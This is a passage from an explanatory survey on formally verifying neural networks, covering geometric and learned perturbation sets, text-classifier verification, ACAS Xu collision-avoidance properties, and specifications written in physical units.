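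Le and Cao repeated the experiment with images of the surface of Mars, where the task is to detect frost. The standard deviation between seeds was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, at radii below a quarter of one brightness step. To test whether seeds that scored well on some images also scored well on others, they split the 100 test images into halves and compared the networks' scores on each. The correlation was at least 0.97 for MNIST but as low as 0.31 for Mars.

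They conclude that picking the best seed may not produce a network that does better on unseen data. For the Mars images, chance could account for much of the low correlation, because a score based on 50 images can easily be off by seven points, more than the typical difference between those networks. The advice is still sensible, because a difference too small to measure reliably is no basis for choosing a seed.

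Tuning can also inflate a published figure. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) note that researchers in this field commonly choose training settings by their test-set results. When the team chose settings on separate images instead, the CIFAR-10 results were worse in every comparison, though part of the drop may be due to having fewer images left for training. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well such networks do on new data.

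They also object to reporting a single pair of accuracies for each method, because each can trade accuracy on unaltered images for certified accuracy to varying degrees. With better tuning, one older method gained nearly 6 points of accuracy on unaltered images over the best published results, and much of the apparent progress at larger radii disappeared.

The proofs still hold for the verified network, but they apply only to its exact weights. A company that retrains its network on new data has to verify it again, and the old score is only a rough guide to the new one. Le and Cao looked at 11 papers that report improvements in certified robustness, including the source of the first section's l2 figures, and none gave a confidence interval.

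## Can a better set of changes replace the ball?

A norm ball small enough to be safe leaves out the moved line, the rotated dog and most other harmless changes to a picture. One remedy is to keep the form of the requirement but replace the ball with a perturbation set that describes a real change, such as a camera tilt, up to a stated limit.

Let θ be a short list of numbers that fixes the size of the change, such as an angle, and let T(x, θ) be the input x after that change. The requirement at x is then

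for all θ in a stated range, argmax f(T(x, θ)) = the true label of x.

The norm ball is a special case in which T adds θ to x, and θ has one number for every pixel. An MNIST ball therefore has 784 parameters, while a rotation has one.

### Following a rotation through pixel space

When software rotates a picture, the new pixels don't line up with the old ones, so for each new pixel the software finds the point it came from in the original and takes a weighted average of the four nearest old pixels. As the angle grows, each pixel brightens or darkens gradually, so the picture's 784 pixel values trace a curve through 784-dimensional space. The curve has no thickness, and it bends because different pixels change at different angles.

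In *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, Balunovic, Baader and colleagues (2019) track one pixel of an MNIST digit as the digit rotates. The pixel's value falls from 0.98 at 0.1 radians to 0.44 at 0.7 radians (about 40 degrees). Because of this pixel alone, an l-infinity ball around the first image would need a radius of at least 0.54 to contain the second. A ball that large also contains a uniformly grey image.

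A verifier needs a set with flat sides, not a curve. The simplest choice is a fixed range for each pixel, but the pixels can then vary independently, so the set includes many images that are not rotations of the original. The team's system, DeepG, instead bounds each pixel's value between two straight lines that depend on the angle. It finds the lower line in three steps.

1. It samples some angles and fits the line that lies closest beneath the sampled values. For this pixel, the line is 1.07 − 0.90 × angle.
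2. Between the samples, the true value could dip below the line. DeepG bounds how fast the gap can change and cuts the range of angles into pieces until it has a tight limit on the dip, which is 0.10 here.
3. It lowers the line by that amount, to 0.97 − 0.90 × angle. The pixel is now certain to lie above the line at every angle from 0 to 45 degrees.

At 0.1 radians the line gives a lower bound of 0.88, while a fixed range for all these angles could give a lower bound no higher than 0.44. The lines also preserve the link between pixels, since they all depend on the same angle. Plain intervals lost this kind of link in the toy network of the first section. An ordinary verifier then takes the enclosed set as its input, and if the proof fails, the process can be repeated on narrower slices of the angle range.

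For rotations of up to 30 degrees either way, DeepG certified 87.8% of the MNIST digits that the network labelled correctly, compared with 7.1% with fixed ranges. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, the figures were 77.0% and 0%.

### Faster proofs and larger pictures

DeepG was slow. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, presents a faster version called Super-DeepG. The best line in DeepG's first step always touches at least one of the sampled values, since a line below all of them could be raised. Super-DeepG therefore uses a formula to find the best line through each sample and keeps the best of these. It also replaces the step-by-step search for the largest dip with a fixed grid, so a graphics processor can handle all the pixels at once.

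The network classified 98 of the first 100 MNIST test images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified all 98 for every rotation up to 30 degrees in either direction. It took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with 210.72 for DeepG, though some of that speedup comes from hardware, because DeepG can't use a graphics processor. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74 of 100 images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65 of them for rotations of up to 10 degrees. That 65% is close to the certified accuracy in the first section's table for l-infinity changes of two brightness steps, although the networks differ and 100 images is a small sample.

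Larger datasets remain difficult. On TinyImageNet, Super-DeepG certified 18 of 100 images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, using slices of 0.02 degrees. The network had not been trained for rotations.

Training can help with geometric changes, as it does with norm balls. *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations* (Yang, Laurel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a verifier fast enough to use during training and was the first to verify geometric robustness for autonomous driving. Cohen and colleagues compared this verifier with their own, Super-DeepG. On MNIST networks trained for the earlier verifier, it took 0.002 seconds per image, against 0.17 for Super-DeepG. On a CIFAR-10 network without such training, it levelled off at 23% of images verified, while Super-DeepG reached 65%. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) uses a tool called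 GeoRobust to compare popular ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, shifting and scaling.

Robustness to combined changes is harder to prove than robustness to a single change. When Balunovic and colleagues allowed small amounts of scaling, rotation, contrast and brightness together, DeepG certified 34.0% of the MNIST digits that the network had labelled correctly. Splitting each parameter's range into ten slices gives ten pieces to check for rotation alone, but 10,000 for all four parameters. Describing changes by their parameters therefore helps a verifier only when there are few parameters.

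The same paper tests whether norm-ball training makes a network robust to small shifts. Random shifts of up to two pixels fooled an ordinary MNIST network on 52.0% of images and a network with l-infinity adversarial training on 45.5%. Training on shifted images cut the rate to 4.0%, and combining both kinds of training cut it to 1.0%. The combination made a bigger difference to the proofs, with DeepG certifying 46.5% of images for the network trained only on shifted images and 77.0% for the one trained both ways. DeepG's straight lines leave some slack around each pixel, which acts like a little noise, so a network that resists noise is easier to certify. The norm ball therefore helped in training even though it was nearly useless for describing shifts.

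### What a range of angles leaves out

An engineer who knows how a camera is mounted can defend a rotation limit of 5 degrees far more easily than an l-infinity radius of 8/255. A geometric specification adds that knowledge, but the proof is only as good as the range of rotations and the formula used to model them. If the range is too wide, the requirement that the label stay the same becomes false, since a handwritten 6 rotated by 180 degrees is a 9.

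The formula can also differ from what physically happens. When a real camera moves, near objects shift more than distant ones and new things come into view at the edges. Neither happens when software rotates a flat picture. Even a camera that only rotates adds fresh sensor noise, so the new photograph lies slightly off the curve. The slack in the straight lines may or may not be enough to include that photograph. A more careful specification would put a small norm ball around every rotated image. Cohen and colleagues want their method to work on a network that finds the runway during landing, but so far it handles only classification.

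None of this solves the coverage problem from the previous section, because somebody else's handwritten 3 is not a rotation of any 3 in the training set.

### Learning the set from pairs of pictures

Nobody has a formula with a few parameters for everything that fog or a moving sun does to a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, propose learning the set from pairs of pictures, one altered and one not. They train a generator g, a network that takes a picture x and a list of numbers z and produces an altered picture. The perturbation set is

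S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ epsilon}.

This is still a norm ball, but it is a ball of instructions to the generator instead of a ball of pixel values.

The generator is a conditional variational autoencoder. During training, one part takes both pictures in a pair and compresses the change into a list of numbers, z, and another part rebuilds the altered picture from z and the original. A penalty keeps the z values for real changes close to the centre of a bell curve, so that a ball around the centre captures most of them. The ball's radius, epsilon, then determines what share of real changes it contains. In the main experiment, the radii 2.7, 3.9 and 10.2 are the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the distance from the centre to the z values for real altered pictures.

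Wong and Kolter want such a set to contain a close approximation of each real altered picture and to give those pictures a high probability. They prove that a generator that does well enough on its training objective has both properties. However, neither property requires every picture in the set to keep the original picture's true label. A generator that sometimes turned a cat into a dog could still approximate every real foggy picture of a cat, and the specification would then require the network to label the dog "cat".

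They tested the approach on CIFAR-10 with twelve kinds of blur, weather and digital damage at the highest severity. The closest generated picture differed from the real one by 0.005 on average. If this is a mean squared error on a 0 to 1 scale, a typical pixel value is off by 0.07, which is more than twice the usual radius of 8/255.

The table shows accuracy on damaged test pictures, on three kinds of damage absent from training, and under an attack that searches the learned set at the two larger radii.

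| Training | Damaged | New kinds of damage | Attack, epsilon = 3.9 | Attack, epsilon = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Directly on damaged pictures | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Adversarial, l-infinity ball | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Adversarial, learned set | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

The network trained on the learned set has an advantage in the last two columns, because the same generator produced its training examples and the attack. The column for new kinds of damage is a fairer test, and this network does best there too. The l-infinity network does surprisingly well under attack, beating the one trained directly on damaged pictures, though it also learned from extra unlabelled photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary damaged pictures is much lower.

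A second experiment used photographs of about a thousand scenes, each under 25 lighting conditions, and tested networks on labeling the material of each part of a scene. Under the strongest attack, adversarial training on the learned set gave 35.4% accuracy, compared with 27.1% for training directly on the photographs. Direct training did better on the photographs themselves, with 45.2% accuracy against 41.7%. The better choice depends on how often the worst lighting occurs.

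These figures come from attacks rather than proofs, but Wong and Kolter also obtained certificates by applying randomized smoothing to z. Each certificate covers every picture the generator can produce within some radius. The collected pairs supply the knowledge of fog or lighting, so nobody needs to write an equation for it. But the certificate does not cover fog that the generator cannot produce, and finding such gaps requires more real photographs.

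### Generating the starting pictures as well

One way around the coverage problem is to have a generator produce the original pictures as well. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) train a separate generator G for each class. G turns a random list of numbers z into a new picture of that class. They call a classifier globally robust if, for at least a share 1 − δ of random lists z, it labels G(z′) correctly for every z′ within epsilon of z. No person has to judge the true label, because the generator for eights, for example, is supposed to produce only eights.

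To check how far this holds, five people were shown 100 generated digits. They identified 96 correctly, and the other four were either unrecognizable or misread. A classifier that failed on 4% of such pictures would therefore do as well as a person.

They first measured plain accuracy on generated digits, without searching near each digit for errors. Three ordinary classifiers scored about 99.8% on the MNIST test set and about 99% on digits from a generator trained on the same data. On digits from a generator trained on rotated, sheared and shifted copies, they scored between 92.8% and 93.8%. If those digits were as legible as the ones people checked, bad drawings explain only part of the drop. Classifiers that were also trained on such copies scored between 95.2% and 97.7%.

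The network from Madry's group, which was trained adversarially on norm balls, scored 93.2% on the harder digits, no better than the ordinary classifiers. This doesn't support Fijalkow and Gupta's claim that it and another network with robust training performed well on those digits.

To prove global robustness, one draws random lists, uses a verifier to try to prove that the network is robust in a small ball around each, and counts the successes. A precision of about one percentage point takes some 10,000 proofs. In 2019, each proof took between dozens of seconds and a few minutes, so at a minute each, a single digit would take about a week. The two researchers judged this too slow for comparing many networks and searched for counterexamples instead, which they found in under a minute.

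The result also depends on the generator. Classifiers scored much the same on two generators trained on separate halves of a larger collection of digits, which suggests that chance differences in training have little effect. But this comparison can't reveal a style of handwriting missing from the whole collection, because both generators would lack it. Unlike the neural activation patterns of the previous section, though, the generator is separate from the network under test, so a bad classifier can fail.

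### Putting a second network in the specification

A generator produces pictures of a concept, but a specification can also use a network that recognises one. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, start from the rule that a car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Writing this as a condition on pixels would mean listing every possible position, shape and colour of a stop sign. They instead train a second network g, called a specification network, to detect stop signs. The rule for the driving network f becomes

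for all x, if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

This rule covers every possible input, so it needs no example picture or epsilon. To check it, a verifier writes both networks as one system of equations that share the same input pixels, then searches for an input where g outputs "yes" and f does not output "decelerate". The team did this with only modest changes to an existing verifier, Marabou.

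Suppose a second network labels an input A whenever x1 exceeds x2 by more than 0.1, and the rule requires the toy network from the first section to label those inputs A too. At (1, 0.8), the second network's label is A, but the toy network has h1 = 0.2, h2 = 0.8 and a margin of −0.5, so its label is B. The verifier's counterexample is a real disagreement between the networks, but the mathematics doesn't determine which one is wrong.

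In the experiments, f was an image classifier, not a driving system. The rule required f to give the matching label whenever g recognised a particular digit or traffic sign. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of 5 to 12 neurons each, and the traffic sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. The verifier found a counterexample in every MNIST case except one that ran out of time, but it proved the rule in every traffic sign case.

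Xie's team suspects that the low resolution made the traffic-sign rule easy to satisfy. Another possibility is that the second network never recognised a sign. An "if … then" rule is true whenever its "if" part is false, so the proof would then be empty. Anyone relying on such a proof should also ask for inputs on which the second network outputs "yes".

The same device can restrict a rule to realistic inputs. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it, and it does this well only for inputs like those it was trained on. Xie's team applied a rule about confidence only to pictures that an autoencoder could rebuild to within a set error. The counterexamples on MNIST looked like random noise without this condition, but the examples they show with it resemble digits. The condition is a rough mathematical stand-in for the data manifold, though it relies on the autoencoder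 to recognise that manifold.

Xie and colleagues suggest training the second network on different data from the first, sharing such networks in public collections, or having regulators and inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV supply them. A regulator could then specify what counts as a stop sign without defining it in pixels.

The rule repeats the second network's mistakes, both misses and false alarms. If g misses a faded sign, the rule doesn't require f to slow down for it. If g reports a sign in a picture of static, f must slow down for the static, and because the rule covers every possible input, f has to copy every false alarm g could raise. A perfect g would avoid this, but it could also detect the car's stop signs itself, much as Tramèr's Lemma 4 shows that a perfect distance is equivalent to a perfect classifier. With an imperfect g, the proof shows that two networks agree. Their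 agreement is useful evidence if they learned from different data and so make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if they learned from similar pictures.

### Why text is different

A slight change to any pixel value leaves a picture looking much the same, but text can't be changed by such small amounts, since there is nothing halfway between the written words "safe" and "unsafe". A language classifier usually turns each word or sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and treats nearby lists as similar in meaning. One can draw a norm ball around an embedding, but most points in it correspond to no sentence, and the sentences it does contain may differ in meaning from the original.

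In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) call this the embedding gap and measure its effects on two classification tasks. The first is recognising when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, since new laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. The second is recognising medical questions. An existing network, Sentence-BERT, supplied the embeddings, and the team's small classifier took 30 numbers for each sentence.

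They compared l-infinity balls with boxes based on sentence meaning. To make each box, they took a sentence, produced variants that should mean the same thing, and embedded them all. They then rotated the axes to get a tighter fit and drew the smallest box containing the embeddings. For the robot questions, the variants in the table come from word-level changes, such as repeating a word or swapping two. For the medical questions, a language model rephrased whole sentences.

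The team then asked how many of the boxes a verifier could prove and how many of a large set of automatically altered sentences fell inside any box. ERAN is an incomplete verifier, and Marabou is a complete one.

| Task and region | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou | Altered sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, ball of radius 0.005 | 88.7% | not given | 1.95% |
| Robot, ball of radius 0.05 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 38.5% |
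| Robot, box from changed words | 1.8% | 11.7% | 47.7% |
| Medical, ball of radius 0.005 | 97.9% | not given | 0.09% |
| Medical, ball of radius 0.05 | 5.0% | 38.0% | 28.5% |
| Medical, box from rephrasing | 50.1% | 61.6% | 28.7% |

Robustness is easy to prove within the smallest balls, but these balls contain very few of the altered sentences (10 of 11,209 for the medical questions). Reporting only the 97.9% figure would make the result look like a success.

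Boxes based on meaning do better than balls of radius 0.05 on both counts. For the robot questions, the boxes and balls have similar average volumes, so most of the gain comes from the boxes' shape. The medical boxes are about 200 times larger than the balls on average, but the verifiers still proved more of the boxes.

Casadio and colleagues treat the 47.7% as encouraging because the boxes fill a tiny part of the space. But that figure includes sentences in any of the boxes, and Marabou proved fewer than one in eight boxes, so the share of sentences inside a proved box could be far lower. The altered sentences also came partly from the same word changes that had shaped the boxes, which makes them an easier test than real users' questions.

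The boxes depend on two assumptions about meaning. The first is that the variants mean the same as the original, but automatic methods do not ensure this. The team left negation out of the medical variants because "no pain when straightening knee" might need a different label from the version with pain. A language model rephrased a question about whether the user was chatting to a human as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer about the chatbot's identity.

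The other assumption is that the embedding keeps different meanings apart. If those two questions were in the same box, a proof would guarantee that the classifier treats them alike. A person can't easily inspect a box for such errors, because there is no way to turn its points back into sentences.

A specification can avoid abstract points by listing allowed word substitutions. The set is then finite, but it contains about 95 trillion sentences if each word in a 20-word sentence has five allowed forms. Several groups therefore enclose the embeddings of all the substitutions in a box and pass the box through the network with interval arithmetic. Someone still has to decide which substitutions are harmless. Changing "good" to "best" may not matter in a film review, but it can change whether one sentence follows from another.

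### How far do guarantees for language models reach?

Casadio and colleagues also list the sizes of the networks in earlier work. Deterministic proofs covered networks of between about 100,000 and a million parameters, and their own classifier has about 10,000. Randomized smoothing, which gives a weaker guarantee, has been used on language models with around a billion parameters. The smoothing studies that reported their sample sizes used between 5,000 and about 30,000 randomly altered copies of each text.

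That survey stops at 2023, so similar guarantees may now cover larger models. But the type of task is also an obstacle. The survey covered classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or which topic a news story belongs to. The guarantee is that certain changes of wording won't change the label.

A chatbot's answer has no fixed label. Different wordings of the same advice can be equally good, so requiring the same output for every rephrased question would be too strict. Requiring answers with the same meaning would need a mathematical test of meaning. A second network could supply that test, but it would have the same problem as the stop-sign detector.

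For the robot question, a designer could aim for a narrower guarantee. A small classifier would recognise the question, and ordinary code would supply a fixed, truthful reply. Casadio's team showed that a verifier can handle the classifier, and the reply needs no proof about language. But the proof doesn't cover Sentence-BERT, the network that turns the user's words into numbers, so the guarantee starts only after that step.

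## What happens when engineers write the requirements?

Most of the requirements so far forbid a network from changing its answer when its input changes in some harmless way. Engineers who know what a network is for can instead state which answers are acceptable in which situations. The oldest benchmark in neural network verification consists of such rules, written for a system that keeps aircraft from colliding.

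### Forty-five networks in place of a table

Large commercial aircraft must carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. The US Federal Aviation Administration is developing a successor, ACAS X, and ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, explain that the table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table, and these need less than 3 megabytes in total.

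Seven quantities describe an encounter. Two of them select the network: the previous advisory, which has five options, and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which has nine settings from 0 to 100 seconds. The other five are the network's inputs:

- the distance to the other aircraft, called the intruder, in feet
- the angle to the intruder, measured from the aircraft's own heading, in radians
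- the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, in radians
- the aircraft's own speed, in feet per second
- the intruder's speed, in feet per second

The network scores five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score, whereas an image classifier picks the class with the highest.

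Designers had earlier tested the system on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests cannot rule out errors at points between those encounters. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues state in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that such networks cannot be certified for aircraft unless someone exhaustively verifies that they are safe.

According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software formulated nine properties for the benchmark. (*Reluplex* and the annual competition both list ten.) The engineers could write these properties because each input is a physical quantity with a known range. An engineer can say what should happen when an intruder is 1,500 feet ahead, but nobody can say what should happen when pixel 412 has a value of 0.3. The engineers also had a record of the intended behaviour in the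 table.

### Property 3 in numbers

Under Property 3, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. The table shows how *Reluplex* turns this into conditions on the inputs and outputs.

| Part of the rule | Condition | In other units |
|---|---|---|
| The intruder is near | Distance from 1,500 to 1,800 feet | 460 to 550 metres |
| It is directly ahead | Angle from −0.06 to 0.06 radians | Within 3.4 degrees of straight ahead |
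| It is flying towards the aircraft | Relative heading of at least 3.10 radians | Within 2.4 degrees of head-on, on one side |
| The aircraft is fast | Own speed of at least 980 feet per second | 1,075 km/h |
| The intruder is fast | Intruder's speed of at least 960 feet per second | 1,053 km/h |
| No false all-clear | "Clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score | |

The English version mentions neither distance nor speed, so whoever wrote the formal version had to add both. The heading condition also covers only half of what the English describes. Headings run from −π to π, and both ends mean head-on, but the condition excludes an intruder at −3.12 radians, which is flying almost straight at the aircraft.

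The rule applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three handle encounters in which the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. The Reluplex verifier proved that all 42 follow the rule in just under eight hours of computing.

The same paper also tested norm balls on one of these networks, using five arbitrary encounters and radii from 0.01 to 0.1. Around the first encounter, the verifier found a counterexample at a radius of 0.05 but proved robustness at 0.025. If each input is scaled so that its full range has a width of 1, a radius of 0.05 lets the distance change by about 3,000 feet, each angle by 18 degrees, and the two speeds by 55 and 60 feet per second. There is no reason in aviation to treat those changes as equivalent. Property 3 has a separate interval for each quantity, so it can allow a wide range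 of speeds but only a narrow range of angles.

The counterexamples also have different consequences for a pilot. If a network violates Property 3, the pilot gets an all-clear while another aircraft approaches head-on from half a kilometre away. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) points out that other wrong advisories could direct a pilot towards the other aircraft. But a counterexample to local robustness may be harmless, because two similar encounters can lie on opposite sides of the boundary between advising a left turn and advising a right turn.

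### The embedding gap

The networks take scaled inputs, so the verifier works with scaled values instead of feet and radians. In its file for Property 3, the distance lies between −0.304 and −0.299, the angle between −0.0095 and 0.0095, the heading between 0.493 and 0.5, and both speeds between 0.3 and 0.5.

Scaling a speed means subtracting the midpoint of its operating range and dividing by the width of the range. The aircraft's own speed runs from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, so 980 becomes (980 − 650)/1,100 = 0.3. The intruder's speed runs from 0 to 1,200, so 960 becomes (960 − 600)/1,200, which is also 0.3. In Property 1, which concerns a distant and much slower intruder, the speed limits of 1,145 and 60 become 0.45 and −0.45. These round numbers suggest that somebody chose the limits on the network's scale and then converted them to feet per second. The form of the rules comes from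 aviation, but some of the numbers may have been chosen for convenience, as epsilon often is.

In *Vehicle*, Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues use the term "embedding gap" for the lack of a practical way to connect proofs about a network's scaled numbers with proofs about the physical system around it. If an engineer converts physical quantities to scaled numbers incorrectly, the verifier can still produce a valid proof, but about the wrong encounters. Casadio's team met the same problem in networks that process sentences.

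Vehicle is a language for writing the requirement in physical units. The user also writes the scaling into the specification, and a compiler works out the conditions on the network's own inputs and outputs. The team's example is a car on a straight road 6 metres wide, with a crosswind. A small network receives the current and previous readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and outputs a change in its sideways velocity. Whenever both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, the network must satisfy

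−1.25 < output + 2 × current reading − previous reading < 1.25.

The network's inputs, x0 and x1, are the two readings, rescaled from between −4 and 4 metres to between 0 and 1. The compiler therefore turns 3.25 metres into 0.90625 and the condition into

2.75 < 16 × x0 − 8 × x1 + output < 5.25.

An engineer who knows the road can check the first version but would struggle with the second. If the verifier, Marabou, finds a counterexample, Vehicle converts it back into metres. The compiler can also turn the same specification into a training objective, and the team used a proof assistant to check that both translations preserve the meaning. If someone retrains the network after verification, Vehicle detects that the file has changed and rejects the old proof.

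Vehicle can also express the ACAS Xu rules in real-world units, as *Compiling High-Level Neural Network Specifications into VNN-LIB Queries* (2024) describes. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) reports on verifying them with unscaled values in CAISAR's high-level language. A small mismatch remained because CAISAR writes its limits in a more precise number format than the networks use.

These languages help only when someone already has a rule to write down. Daggitt and colleagues say this makes Vehicle hard to apply to vision and language. Vehicle also inherits Marabou's restriction to linear conditions.

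### When the rule is wrong

Engineers who know the domain can still write an incorrect requirement. Property 2 covers the same distant, slow intruder as Property 1 and requires that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks that *Reluplex* tested it on, and the team later determined that this was acceptable. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so one that has just issued a turn may continue it even though the intruder is far away.

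The property stayed in the benchmark anyway. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) introduces a method for counting "unsafe inputs" and uses Property 2 to show why the count matters in a safety-critical setting. For one network, it reports that at least 2.35% of the inputs covered by the property violate it. The count may be right, but these inputs are not unsafe by the earlier judgement.

Exceptions can also get lost. Kaulen and colleagues explain that the competition follows later work by the original team in checking Properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks, including the three that were exempt from Property 3. For those three, an all-clear might be reasonable because the aircraft are far apart in height.

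Even the original table may be wrong. When a network violated Property 8, which limits the advisories after a weak left turn, the Reluplex team attributed the violation to the network because its output disagreed with the table, and they planned to retrain it. But *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) checked the properties on an exact copy of the tables and also found counterexamples, including to properties that others had verified on the networks. An engineer then has to decide whether the table or the property is wrong.

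Still, these mistakes are easier to discuss than a badly chosen epsilon. A pilot can look at a counterexample to Property 2 and say whether the advisory was reasonable.

### Rules about physics and consequences

Engineers can also write rules for networks that do not control anything. Qin, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed three kinds of such rules in *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019).

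The first comes from physics. A pendulum with friction loses energy as it swings, so a network that predicts its next position and speed should never predict a gain. For a pendulum of mass m and length l, at height h and turning at a rate ω, the energy is

E = m × g × h + ½ × m × l² × ω²,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The specification requires E at the predicted next state to be no greater than E at the current state.

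The second concerns the task that uses the network's answer. If an accounting program adds up handwritten digits, reading a 3 as a 4 makes the total wrong by 1, while reading it as a 9 makes it wrong by 6. The specification limits the expected error in the total. If a network gives a 90% probability to 3 and 10% to 9, and the other digits in the sum are certain, the expected error is 0.6. In the experiments, the limit was 1 for a sum of two digits.

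The third specification accounts for what the labels mean. Mistaking a truck for a ship is usually less serious than mistaking it for a frog, so the specification assigns a distance to each pair of labels. It then limits the average distance between the true label and the network's answers, weighted by the probability of each answer. Local robustness treats all these mistakes as equally bad.

Checking the pendulum's energy rule revealed a difference between two networks with similar test accuracy. At a radius of 0.06, the verifier could prove the rule around 64.16% of test states for one network and only 34.53% for the other. When the team let each network predict 200 steps in a row, the first network's pendulum stayed much closer to the true motion and came to rest, while the second's kept swinging. This is a single pair of networks, and the team had trained the first with a penalty for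 breaking the energy rule, but the result shows that checking a physical requirement can reveal a fault that test accuracy does not.

In all three cases, the domain knowledge is in the condition on the output. For the inputs, Qin and colleagues used l-infinity balls around test examples, because it is hard to define the set of all reasonable pictures of a digit. That reason is weaker for the pendulum, whose state is only three numbers and whose energy should fall from any starting point. The team even checked a grid of 239,000 states to see how much its faster method missed.

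The Collins Aerospace benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft components contains similar rules. The 2025 competition checked whether the prediction moves in a consistent direction as sensor readings shift by 5% to 20%, and whether it falls within an expected range when the readings do. A violation could mean replacing a part too early or too late. As with Qin's specifications, the rule about direction applies only near examples from a test set.

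### From one advisory to a whole encounter

Each ACAS Xu property concerns a single advisory, but whether two aircraft collide depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft respond.

Property 3 illustrates the problem. The two aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more and will meet in less than a second. Even an immediate strong turn would move an aircraft only about 22 feet sideways in that time. The standard definition of a near mid-air collision is a horizontal distance of less than 500 feet with no vertical separation. If the two aircraft are at the same height, one that follows the required advice would still come far too close to the other.

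Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove that the networks prevent collisions over whole encounters. To simplify the task, they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every advisory immediately, constant speeds and an intruder that flies in a straight line. They then worked backwards from collisions.

1. Divide all possible collisions into small groups by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the vertical separation is changing. The first attempt had 1,267,200 groups.
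2. For each group, calculate exactly where the two aircraft could have been one second earlier.
3. Round those earlier situations to a grid, run the network on each grid point, and discard any for which it outputs a different advisory from the one that leads to the collision.
4. Repeat from the situations that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to that group of collisions. If the aircraft end up more than 60,760 feet apart, which is beyond the system's range, the method has found a complete encounter that ends in a collision.

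Rounding leaves a finite number of inputs to try, so the method only has to run the networks, not analyse their layers. When it finds a collision, Bak and Tran replay the encounter on the original networks to check that rounding didn't cause it. If the aircraft miss each other in the replay, Bak and Tran try again with a finer grid.

They usually found a collision within a minute, and it also occurred with the original networks. In one encounter, a slow aircraft started turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but could not get out of the way. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the aircraft was already leaving the path of an intruder coming from behind, but the system turned it back.

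A third collision came after 159 seconds. A few seconds before it, the advisory switched from weak left to strong right, just as the angle to the intruder passed from −π to π. These two values are the same direction in the air but opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran consider this jump in the input a strong candidate for the cause. If they are right, the way the designers represented the angle as a number helped cause the collision.

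Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Batches of 1.5 million encounters averaged 17 collisions in level flight and 0.07 when the vertical separation was changing. The backward method also proved safety in a narrower setting, where the aircraft's own speed was between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. That proof took 32 minutes. It covers only the version with rounded inputs and depends on the same favourable assumptions.

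Proofs about single advisories establish little about whether the networks prevent collisions. Property 3 holds for every network used in level flight, yet those networks can still steer an aircraft into a collision. The networks are an early prototype, so these results don't show that an operational system is unsafe.

### Single decisions that add up to safety

The rule for the car in the crosswind also concerns a single decision, but it guarantees that the car stays on the road because Daggitt's team derived it from a model of how the car moves.

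If the car kept moving as before, its next position would be twice the current reading minus the previous one. Adding the network's output gives a predicted position, which the rule keeps within 1.25 metres of the centre of the road. Each sensor reading can be wrong by 0.25 metres, and because the current reading counts twice, the prediction can be wrong by 0.75 metres. The wind can shift the car by 1 metre more than expected. The car can therefore be at most 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is exactly half the width of the road.

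The limit of 3.25 metres for the readings is half the road's width plus the sensor error, so if the car is on the road now, its readings are within the limit. The rule then applies and keeps the car on the road at the next step. The team checked this argument in a proof assistant and used Marabou for the network's part. They call the example a toy, since a real car also has to steer around obstacles and reach a destination.

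Others have taken the same approach with aircraft. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) starts from a set of advisories that Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues had already proved safe for any length of time, given how aircraft move. A verifier then checks whether the network chooses only advisories from that set. The verifier therefore doesn't have to follow the network and the aircraft together through each encounter.

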